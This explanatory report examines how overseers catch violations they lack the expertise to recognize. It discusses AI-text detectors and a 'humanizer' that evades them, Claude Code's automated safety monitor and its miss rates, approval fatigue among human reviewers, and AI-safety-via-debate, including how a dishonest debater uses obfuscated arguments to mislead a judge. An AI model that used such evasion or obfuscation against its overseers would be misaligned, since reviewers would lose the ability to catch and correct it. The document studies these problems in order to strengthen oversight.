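# How overseers detect violations they lack the expertise to recognize

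## What it means to supervise work you cannot judge

People who manage, regulate or pay for specialist work are often responsible for work they could not do themselves and cannot fully assess. A hospital board is responsible for surgery, and a court relies on the legal research of the lawyers who appear before it. The overseer is the person or body with this responsibility. Generative AI has made this situation more common, because an employee can use a chatbot to produce a fluent document in an afternoon on a subject that neither the employee nor the manager knows well.

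A manager must approve a forty-page market report before it goes to a client. The report reads well and cites sixty sources. The manager cannot tell from reading it whether all the sources exist, whether a chatbot wrote the text (which the client's contract forbids), or whether the analyst pasted the client's sales figures into a chatbot. The manager could look up the sources in a few hours, but could not learn from the report, even with unlimited time, whether the analyst had shared the sales figures.

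All three problems appeared in a 2026 British ruling. The immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal was considering two applications that cited nonexistent court decisions, and supervising lawyers had signed statements of truth without noticing. The tribunal held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is "likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, according to EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse*. One solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT, which the tribunal treated as placing them in the public domain, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. In one case the tribunal suspected AI use but never confirmed it, mainly because the solicitor did not understand how their own firm used AI, according to the law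 firm Bates Wells.

### Three violations and the traces they leave

A violation, in what follows, is a breach of a rule on confidentiality, checking or disclosure, whether or not anyone intended it.

A leak happens when someone puts confidential material into an AI tool that should not hold it. The evidence lies outside the work, in network logs or, in bad cases, in exposed data. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT, triggering several automated security warnings (MeriTalk). A letter from US Senator Grassley (2026) cites reporting that the Department of Homeland Security then held an internal review. CISA says Gottumukkala had permission. The warnings detected the uploads, but whether the uploads broke a rule depended on what his superiors had allowed.

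Logs also cover only monitored traffic. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that the security vendor Harmonic found sensitive information in 4.4 percent of the chatbot prompts and 22 percent of the uploaded files it examined, and that about a quarter of the sensitive prompts went through the free version of ChatGPT. Underhill's *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns* (2025) reports a similar finding from another vendor, LayerX, that staff often paste company data from personal accounts that bypass the employer's controls. Both vendors have an interest in making the problem look large, but an employer that monitors only its own licensed accounts will miss whatever goes through the others.

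Unchecked output is AI-generated material that someone passes on without the verification their role requires. It can leave false statements in the work, which anyone can find by looking them up, but only if the AI made a mistake. A lawyer who files ten chatbot-supplied citations unread has broken the same rule as the lawyers in the tribunal case, but if all ten are genuine, looking them up won't expose the violation. Counting false citations therefore undercounts failures to check, and the undercount grows as AI models make fewer mistakes.

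Hidden AI use means using AI where a rule forbids it, or failing to disclose it where a rule requires disclosure. It may leave no evidence, since the finished text can be accurate and the confidential files untouched, although automated detection of AI prose has become very good. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models as detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the texts that AI had written entirely and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

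Mixed authorship is harder to detect. On a smaller sample, the best model identified AI prose 81 percent of the time when a person had supplied the ideas, although that category includes texts in which the AI had changed only a few words. When a person wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, the leading commercial models identified the source of the ideas between 30 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. Identifying authorship correctly also doesn't establish whether the rules allowed the help.

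### Recognition, detection and how to measure them

Recognition means seeing from the work itself that someone broke a rule. Detection is broader and includes learning of the violation in any way. The tribunal could recognize the false citations by searching for them. It learned of the ChatGPT upload because a solicitor said it had happened, and a judge with no idea how ChatGPT works could have learned of it the same way.

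A detection channel is a route by which violations come to an overseer's attention, such as tips from colleagues, audits of finished work, incident reports, or automated checks. Three numbers describe how well a channel works. Its detection rate is the share of all violations, including those nobody finds, that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations.

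People easily confuse the last two, and some published figures help to separate them. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model writes and runs software. In its "auto mode" a second model examines risky actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. The detection rate *d* is therefore 83 percent and the false-positive rate *f* is 0.4 percent. Precision also depends on *p*, the share of all actions that are dangerous:

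precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If one action in a hundred is dangerous, the check blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones out of 10,000, so roughly two blocks in three are justified. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the same check blocks about 8 dangerous actions and still about 40 harmless ones, so only roughly one block in six is justified. This hardly matters when the software can respond to a blocked command by trying something else, but it matters a good deal if each flag starts a disciplinary case against a person.

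Nobody can calculate a detection rate from caught cases alone, because it also requires an estimate of the violations that nobody caught. A compliance office that catches 40 leaks in a year has caught 80 percent of them if staff committed 50, but one percent if staff committed 4,000. The office's records would look the same in both cases. A rising count doesn't show that the rate has improved, since it could come from more violations or from more diligent searching.

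One way to estimate how many violations overseers miss is to ask people. In a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, summarized by ASIS International, 43 percent of AI users said they share sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. These answers depend on respondents' candor and on what they count as sensitive. Another way is to plant violations. Someone who inserts a hundred known faults into a stream of work knows the exact denominator for the detection rate, at least for faults of that kind.

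Without some cases where the right answer is known, overseers can't measure even the false-positive rate. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of published research. Neither flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Karr and colleagues decline to call these flags false positives because nobody knows which abstracts were written with AI.

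### Whether a channel scales

A channel that works for ten reports a month may fail when it receives ten thousand, or when nobody in the organization understands the reports. Three tests help determine whether a channel will still work under those conditions.

One question is how much it costs to check each additional piece of work. A careful human reading costs about as much for the thousandth report as for the first. Automated checks are far cheaper. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per thousand documents to run a general-purpose AI model as a detector, compared with $376 at list price for the specialist detector Pangram. The total cost also includes paying people to follow up on flagged work, and that amount can be hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability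 target, people had to review 39.2 percent of the work for one system and 29.6 percent for the other.

The expertise test asks how much the checker must know. After the citation cases, the Upper Tribunal changed its claim form for judicial review, so that lawyers must now certify that each authority exists, that a reader can locate it from the citation, and that it supports the point it is cited for. A clerk with a database can check existence and location. Judging support takes a lawyer, and in an obscure area it takes a specialist. Channels that turn a question of support into a question of existence therefore go further than channels that don't. (The research field called scalable oversight works on the hardest version of this, in which people or weaker AI models must judge the work of stronger ones.)

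A detection channel may stop working once violators know about it. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged about 97 percent of abstracts that an AI model had written afresh from the article. The researchers then ran all the AI versions through a "humanizer", a commercial program that rewords text to evade detectors, and both detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent. Before this step, Pangram had flagged 64 to 80 percent of abstracts that AI had merely polished, so an author who openly used AI for editing was more likely to be flagged than one who cheated and used a humanizer. The study covers one humanizer and an older version of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues tested. Newer detectors may do better, but evading the ones in this study took only a subscription to the humanizer. Employees who know that their company monitors its chatbot accounts can similarly avoid detection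 by using a chatbot on a phone.

### Volume as an obstacle in its own right

The familiar obstacle to supervision is work that is too difficult for the overseer to judge. Research from 2026 on AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own, gives as much weight to the quantity of work. Anthropic (2026), for example, says it merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks like a peak, since the chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows about 17,000 a day early that month and 30,401 on the busiest day. Even 17,000 is nearly a sevenfold rise in under four months, and no company trains reviewers at that rate.

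*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broadest argument about what this does to people, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, yet judging each request for approval takes expertise in the task. People who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time they also lose skill, because they no longer do the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails. Finally, if developers train agents on user approval, the agents learn from tired users to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

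These steps are not equally well supported. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. The evidence on skill loss is early and comes partly from other kinds of automation. Fatigue has the most direct evidence, including a large experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which Claude Code asked permission to run commands, and in each session the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published this to justify a product change, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. But rejecting the commands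 took no unusual expertise, so difficulty cannot explain much of the failure.

Experienced professionals describe something similar. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, found too much code to check properly, and took shortcuts such as treating a passed test as proof that the code was correct. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, when agents produced far less code than they do now.

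Adding more review can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automated guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe because its routine referrals use up the attention that the dangerous action needed. This is a modeling result, with no human reviewers in the experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for AI agents that work across organizations, calls the end state "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. It is hard to notice because reviewers keep approving actions. Saturation matters because many systems depend on human judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 percent relied primarily on human evaluation.

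One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to weigh, whereas an agent asks a person to authorize actions in a plan that is already running. The Anthropic figures give the objection some support of a different kind. Users approved 97 percent of individual commands but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. People evidently do push back when a decision is large enough to be worth their attention.

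There is less agreement about the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping human reviewers but changing their working conditions, with larger units of work to approve, enforced breaks, and regular practice without AI. Anthropic moved most individual approvals to software, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Either way, an organization needs to know what its human reviewers still catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this with canaries, which are known errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. They caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is open to Goodhart's law, under which a measure loses its value once people start working toward it.

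## Theory: how a violation can be caught by someone who would not recognize it

Patients, car owners and legislators relied on work they could not judge long before chatbots existed. Economists and political scientists have studied why this encourages cheating, who besides the overseer might notice it, and how large penalties must be when most cheating goes unnoticed. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied how an overseer can decide whether to believe an accusation.

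### Why the buyer's ignorance invites cheating

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying for it and can judge a wine after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is a standard example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, so the driver never learns that a repair was unnecessary. A bad outcome doesn't prove neglect either, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup can still start to hurt.

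The same expert usually diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter describe how this tempts the expert to provide more than the customer needs, to provide too little, or to charge for better work than the customer got. A law firm does the third when it bills a client for checking citations it never checked.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, analyze the conditions under which the temptation disappears. One is verifiability, meaning the customer can confirm what the seller did, for instance by inspecting the replaced part, without knowing whether the car needed it. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic $20 and a major one $60. If the mechanic charges $50 and $110, the profit is $30 on the minor repair and $50 on the major one, so the mechanic earns more by recommending the major repair to everyone. If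 the prices are $50 and $90, the profit is $30 either way, and the mechanic has no financial reason to lie, provided he can't do the minor repair and bill for the major one. A customer can work this out knowing the two costs and nothing else about cars.

Liability obliges the seller to solve the customer's problem. A mechanic who must get the car running, and who charges the same price for any repair, will do the cheapest repair that works. *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021) summarizes earlier research which found that, in theory, liability is enough to make a market with a single seller efficient and free of fraud, whether or not buyers can verify the treatment.

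*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions in a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which only the sellers knew what each customer needed. Liability made the market much more efficient. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, though in theory it should have worked just as well. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect, and competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were also liable.

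The result is less encouraging for overseers than it looks, because the experiment's rules enforced liability by making it impossible for a liable seller to provide too little. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice the shortfall and prove it, which the buyer of a credence good can't do. Liability works for false citations because anyone can look them up afterwards, but liability for pasting a client's figures into a chatbot depends on evidence that the client will probably never see.

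A second opinion can help, but it requires another fee, and a second mechanic who hopes to win the job also has reason to mislead. An adviser who sells only diagnoses has less reason to exaggerate. But even an honest adviser needs evidence to examine, and a finished report contains no trace of a leak.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions in search of violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. By the early 1980s, critics commonly said that Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies, because its committees made so few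 systematic inquiries. The paper argued that these critics had overlooked most of the oversight that took place, since legislators did little patrolling but had set up a great many fire alarms.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought this a sensible choice. A legislator on patrol spends most of the time on decisions that have upset nobody, and a patrol that checks only a sample will miss many decisions that have upset someone. A complaint comes from someone who cares about the result and has already done much of the searching. Statutes are also often vague, and complaints help legislators learn what their supporters regard as a violation. Legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction, according to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*.

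Complaints are useful to an overseer without expertise because the complainant recognizes the violation. A judge who has never worked in an area of law can learn of a false citation from the opposing lawyer, who knows the area and badly wants to win.

But fire-alarm oversight works only if someone knows there is something to complain about. According to Hall and Miler (2008), the premise of the fire-alarm account is that disaffected interests "will invariably sound" the alarm. That is plausible for an industry association with lawyers on its staff, but much less so for a client whose sales figures an analyst has pasted into a chatbot, or for a job applicant who does not know that an algorithm screened them out. The applicant's case is a problem for New York City, which relies on complaints to enforce its law on automated hiring tools. Failing to check output also draws no complaints when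 the output happens to be correct, because nobody is harmed.

An overseer who relies on alarms is therefore more likely to catch a violation the more visibly it hurts someone able to complain. This may suit a legislator, who mostly wants to fix what angers voters, but not a data protection officer, who is responsible for every leak, including those whose victims never find out.

Someone also has to respond to the complaint. Hall and Miler note that researchers know far more about the institutions through which Congress controls agencies than about when individual legislators decide to step in. Whoever responds then has to judge the complaint. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps of scholars. One assumes that bureaucrats systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication. The other assumes that oversight is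 enough to prevent this. Neither assumption is safe in general, because a rival's complaint may be as self-serving as the agency's denial.

### Deterrence, and an example with 10,000 documents

Catching violations is partly a means of preventing them. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, applied ordinary economic reasoning to the question of how much a society should spend on doing so. A person who is considering a violation compares the gain *g* with the penalty *F*, weighted by the probability *p* that someone discovers and punishes the violation. For a person who is neutral about risk, the penalty deters only if

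*p* × *F* > *g*

Becker treats both *p* and *F* as policy choices. Spending on police and courts raises the probability, and lawmakers set the size and form of the punishment. Since only the product of the two matters in this simple version, an overseer who rarely catches anyone can compensate with a heavier penalty, which is usually cheaper than searching more.

Suppose an organization produces 10,000 documents a year and 200 of them break a rule. An expert audits a random 500, which will contain about 10 of the violations. The expert recognizes 80 percent of those, so the audit catches about 8 of the 200, or 4 percent. To deter violations, the penalty must therefore exceed 25 times the gain. If breaking the rule saves an employee two hours of checking, the penalty must exceed 50 hours' pay.

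An overseer who recognizes only 10 percent of violations will catch 1 in the same sample. Suppose instead that nobody audits the documents, but three outsiders, perhaps a client, an opposing lawyer and a clerk at a regulator, read each one. Each outsider has a 2 percent chance of recognizing and reporting a violation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, so they catch about 12. Each outsider is one-fortieth as likely as the expert to catch a violation in a document they read, but together they catch more because they read every document and the expert reads only one in twenty.

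Then volume rises tenfold while the audit staff stays the same size. The audit still catches 8 violations, but there are now 2,000, so its detection rate falls to 0.4 percent. The penalty for skipping two hours of checking would have to exceed 500 hours' pay, about a quarter of a working year. The outsiders maintain their detection rate only if each document still has three readers. If they complete only 30,000 readings, as before, they catch about 12 of the 2,000 violations.

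| Who checks | Documents | Violations caught | Detection rate | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audits 500 | 10,000 | 8 of 200 | 4% | 25 × gain |
| Non-expert audits 500 | 10,000 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 200 × gain |
| Three outsiders per document | 10,000 | 12 of 200 | 5.9% | 17 × gain |
| Expert audits 500 | 100,000 | 8 of 2,000 | 0.4% | 250 × gain |
| Three outsiders per document | 100,000 | 118 of 2,000 | 5.9% | 17 × gain |
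| Outsiders, 30,000 readings in all | 100,000 | 12 of 2,000 | 0.6% | 167 × gain |

The outsiders' figures are optimistic in some respects. They depend on the three readers noticing different things. If all three spot the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, their combined detection rate drops toward 2 percent. The figures also leave out false accusations. If each outsider wrongly reports one innocent document in a thousand, the original 10,000 documents produce about 29 false tips along with the 12 true ones. With 100,000 documents and three readers for each, the overseer receives about 412 tips, of which 118 are true, and someone has to investigate them all.

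A random audit can also be used to estimate how common violations are. If an auditor known to recognize 80 percent of violations finds 8 in a sample of 500, the sample probably contained about 10, and the full 10,000 documents about 200. (With numbers this small, the audit could easily have found 5 or 11 by chance.) Tips don't allow such an estimate, because nobody knows how many readers saw a problem and kept quiet. But the audit's estimate will be wrong if the assumed recognition rate is wrong. An auditor who recognizes 10 percent of violations, but believes they recognize them all, would probably find about 1 of those 10 and estimate the total at 20.

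Deterrence has limits that the formula leaves out. The penalty is capped, since an employer can do little worse to most employees than dismiss them. People respond to their perceived chance of being caught, which may be far from the real one. And an employee who believes that a chatbot keeps uploads private isn't weighing a penalty, although a penalty for carelessness might have led them to check.

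Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence too. If a check catches a share *d* of violators and wrongly accuses a share *f* of people who obeyed the rule, obeying lowers the chance of punishment by only *d* − *f*. A penalty *F* then deters a violation that gains the violator *g* only if (*d* − *f*) × *F* > *g*. A check that catches 6 percent of violators and accuses 2 percent of the innocent deters no better than one that catches 4 percent and wrongly accuses nobody. Raising the penalty to make up for a low detection rate also raises what each wrongly accused person suffers.

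People who break a rule repeatedly tend to get caught eventually. If an audit catches 4 percent of violations, someone who breaks the rule 20 times has a 56 percent chance of being caught at least once.

### Choosing whom to believe

An overseer who receives a tip may have to decide whom to believe. For example, a colleague says that a report misrepresents its sources, the analyst who wrote it denies this, and the manager doesn't know the subject well enough to tell who is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice, and he considers five kinds of evidence.

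The novice can listen to the experts' arguments but usually can't assess them directly, because many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and may take this as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman considers this evidence delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. It has probably become weaker since 2001, as anyone can now have a chatbot write a fluent reply to any objection.

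The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with some probability theory that this can add nothing. Let *H* be the claim that the report represents its sources fairly, and suppose a reviewer X endorses it. How far this should move the manager depends on the ratio

P(X endorses | *H*) / P(X endorses | not *H*)

If X endorses 90 percent of fair reports and 30 percent of unfair ones, the ratio is 3. An endorsement from a second reviewer, Y, multiplies it by

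P(Y endorses | X endorses and *H*) / P(Y endorses | X endorses and not *H*)

If Y is as accurate as X and works independently, this ratio is also 3, and the two endorsements together have a ratio of 9. If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong. The second endorsement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. If three reviewers each ask the same AI model whether the report is sound, their endorsements together provide little more evidence than one.

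David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle, arguing that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is correct for followers who copy indiscriminately, but some followers choose carefully whom to follow, and their choice is some evidence about the person they chose. An overseer can often find out which kind of follower a reviewer is by asking how they reached their view.

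Credentials and ratings are a third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because certifiers approve experts who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers themselves accept. Credentials therefore pass on any mistakes that a profession shares. They are also evidence of ability more than of conduct. For example, the supervising lawyers in the Upper Tribunal cases were qualified to check citations but did not check them.

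Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that company money distorted the conclusions, since companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of the more promising drugs. In a workplace dispute, both sides commonly have something at stake, since the accused wants to keep their job and the accuser may want to take it over. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder for an outsider to see.

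Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers, despite seeming unable to, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether there is one. Likewise, a car owner who can't repair an engine can hear that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. An expert who keeps getting such things right, where a guess would almost certainly fail, must know something about the subject. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

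Evidence of a track record is often missing. As Goldman says, a juror can't research the records of rival expert witnesses. Some violations never become obvious to anyone, so a reviewer who has approved a hundred reports containing undetected leaks appears to have a perfect record. But an organization can create a track record by planting known errors, or canaries, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A manager who knows where the errors are can score a reviewer without understanding the rest of the work.

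### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

Except for the experts' arguments, all of Goldman's evidence concerns the people in a dispute rather than the disputed claim. Computer scientists have studied how well a weak checker can test the claim itself. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, while multiplying them together to confirm the answer takes almost none. Interactive proofs extend this idea by having a verifier with little computing power question a far more powerful prover, under rules that make the verifier very unlikely to accept a false claim.

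Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements for or against the answers. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

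Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. The judge cannot count them, but the rules require Alice to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. At least one figure must be wrong, so the other debater, Bob, points to it, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they reach a single number that Alice has counted wrongly. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that one number is prime. Alice could not have escaped by lying about a different part of the range, because a false total always requires a false count in at least one half.

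Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a measure of how much this adds. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to compute (the class P). A judge who is shown a solution can also handle questions whose solutions are quick to check (NP). Irving and colleagues show that a judge watching a perfectly played debate can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy for human judges, not a prediction, and support it with only a small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

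The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. In a procedure called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, mostly to locate the step. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Similarly, if an opponent says that source 37 in the forty-page market report does not exist, the manager looks up one source instead of sixty.

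These results apply to an actual overseer only if several assumptions hold. The debaters must be about equally capable, since Alice can get away with a lie that Bob can't refute. The judge must rule correctly on the final small question, and people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Irving and colleagues also say that debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Most claims about leaks and hidden AI use therefore can't be usefully debated from the finished work alone, because the evidence is elsewhere. An opponent with access to the network logs could point to the relevant line.

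Showing the judge evidence can be a problem when the evidence is confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a debater can establish a claim without revealing the secret that proves it. It extends an earlier impossibility result for a single prover to debate, using an abstract model in which both debaters and the judge consult the same black-box source of answers. In this model, when the honest opponent has limited computing power, no general method can guarantee that the opponent and judge cannot recover the secret by pooling what they saw. Specific kinds of secret may still be protectable, but a company that investigates a leak by debate should expect to show the leaked material to more people.

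Theorists have focused most on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and in 2020 Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Alice, the dishonest debater, breaks a false claim into many smaller ones, at least one of which must be false. Her opponent, Bob, may know that there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it in any feasible amount of time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't simply write out everything in a form that a person could check, because that version can be too long for even the AI to produce.

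Later protocols recover part of the original promise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time, though only for a restricted class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) covers more problems. Under its protocol, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in its parts don't overturn the whole.

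*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows why stability matters so much. Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a question support it, and she says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks at random from the papers she counts as support, the chance that he picks one she lied about is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1 in 4. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's argument is this sensitive.

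When each paper needs an argument of its own, Bob's chances of success at each level are multiplied together. With three levels of such arguments, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95 percent chance. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take nearly a million judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them.

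The drawback is that a true claim can't win under these rules if the only argument for it is fragile, and much professional work relies on fragile arguments. Suppose a legal brief has sixty citations and fails if any one of them is false. If one is false, an opponent who picks a citation at random has a 1 in 60 chance of finding it. To find it reliably, either the opponent must already know where it is or someone must check all sixty.

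## Case reports: who noticed false citations, leaks and hidden AI use

In August 2025 Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found a false citation in a 237-page government report. He spotted it without working through the footnotes, because it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of.

### Deloitte in Australia

The consulting firm Deloitte had written the report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which agreed to pay about A$439,000 for it. DEWR wanted an independent check of the rules and software it uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The book was *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly a study of Australia's benefits agency by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law.

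Rudge saw the book's title while messaging a friend about the report, and said he "would've studied that book if it existed" (Karp, 2025, *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors*). The title was also outside Crawford's field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge's accounts differ slightly on how quickly he was sure. He told the Associated Press that he knew at once, but according to *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025), he first knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the works attributed to them. In both accounts, he started from knowing what had been published on his subject. Someone without that knowledge who searched for the book and found nothing might have assumed it was obscure.

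Rudge emailed journalists at the *Australian Financial Review*. Their questions reached DEWR on August 22, seven weeks after the date on the final report.

DEWR had looked at the footnotes before that. According to emails it later released, an official sent Deloitte a list of corrections on July 1, three days before the final report. The official had found broken links in eleven footnotes and a few problems with page numbers. None of the corrections concerned whether the cited works existed, and the citations to the invented books had no links to test.

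Deloitte replied on the evening of August 22 that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list, and it sent corrections. These replaced six citations to various pages of the nonexistent book with citations to one real chapter that Crawford had co-written. Anyone could confirm that the chapter existed, but judging whether it supported the report required knowing the chapter. Janina Boughey, who also co-wrote it, said that Deloitte's statements "don't seem to have been drawn from a reading of our work", according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025). Crawford agreed.

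By August 27 Rudge had found a worse error, an invented quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a set of court orders that contain no such paragraphs, and had misspelled the judge's name. The faulty account of the case was in the body of the report, which Deloitte had said contained no errors.

Deloitte disclosed the cause in a September 2 letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees the contracting panel. Its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete the citations in the right style. Staff then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte also said it had told DEWR the cause of the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had never told it that AI was behind the false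 citations. DEWR has also released her letter. She demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587, and Deloitte agreed.

An outsider found the unchecked output, and Deloitte confirmed the undisclosed AI use under pressure. The firm disclosed less publicly than privately. According to its covering letter, the revised report's new passage on AI recorded the code analysis that DEWR had approved. The letter gave no specific cause for the citation errors. In October Deloitte's chief executive apologized and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

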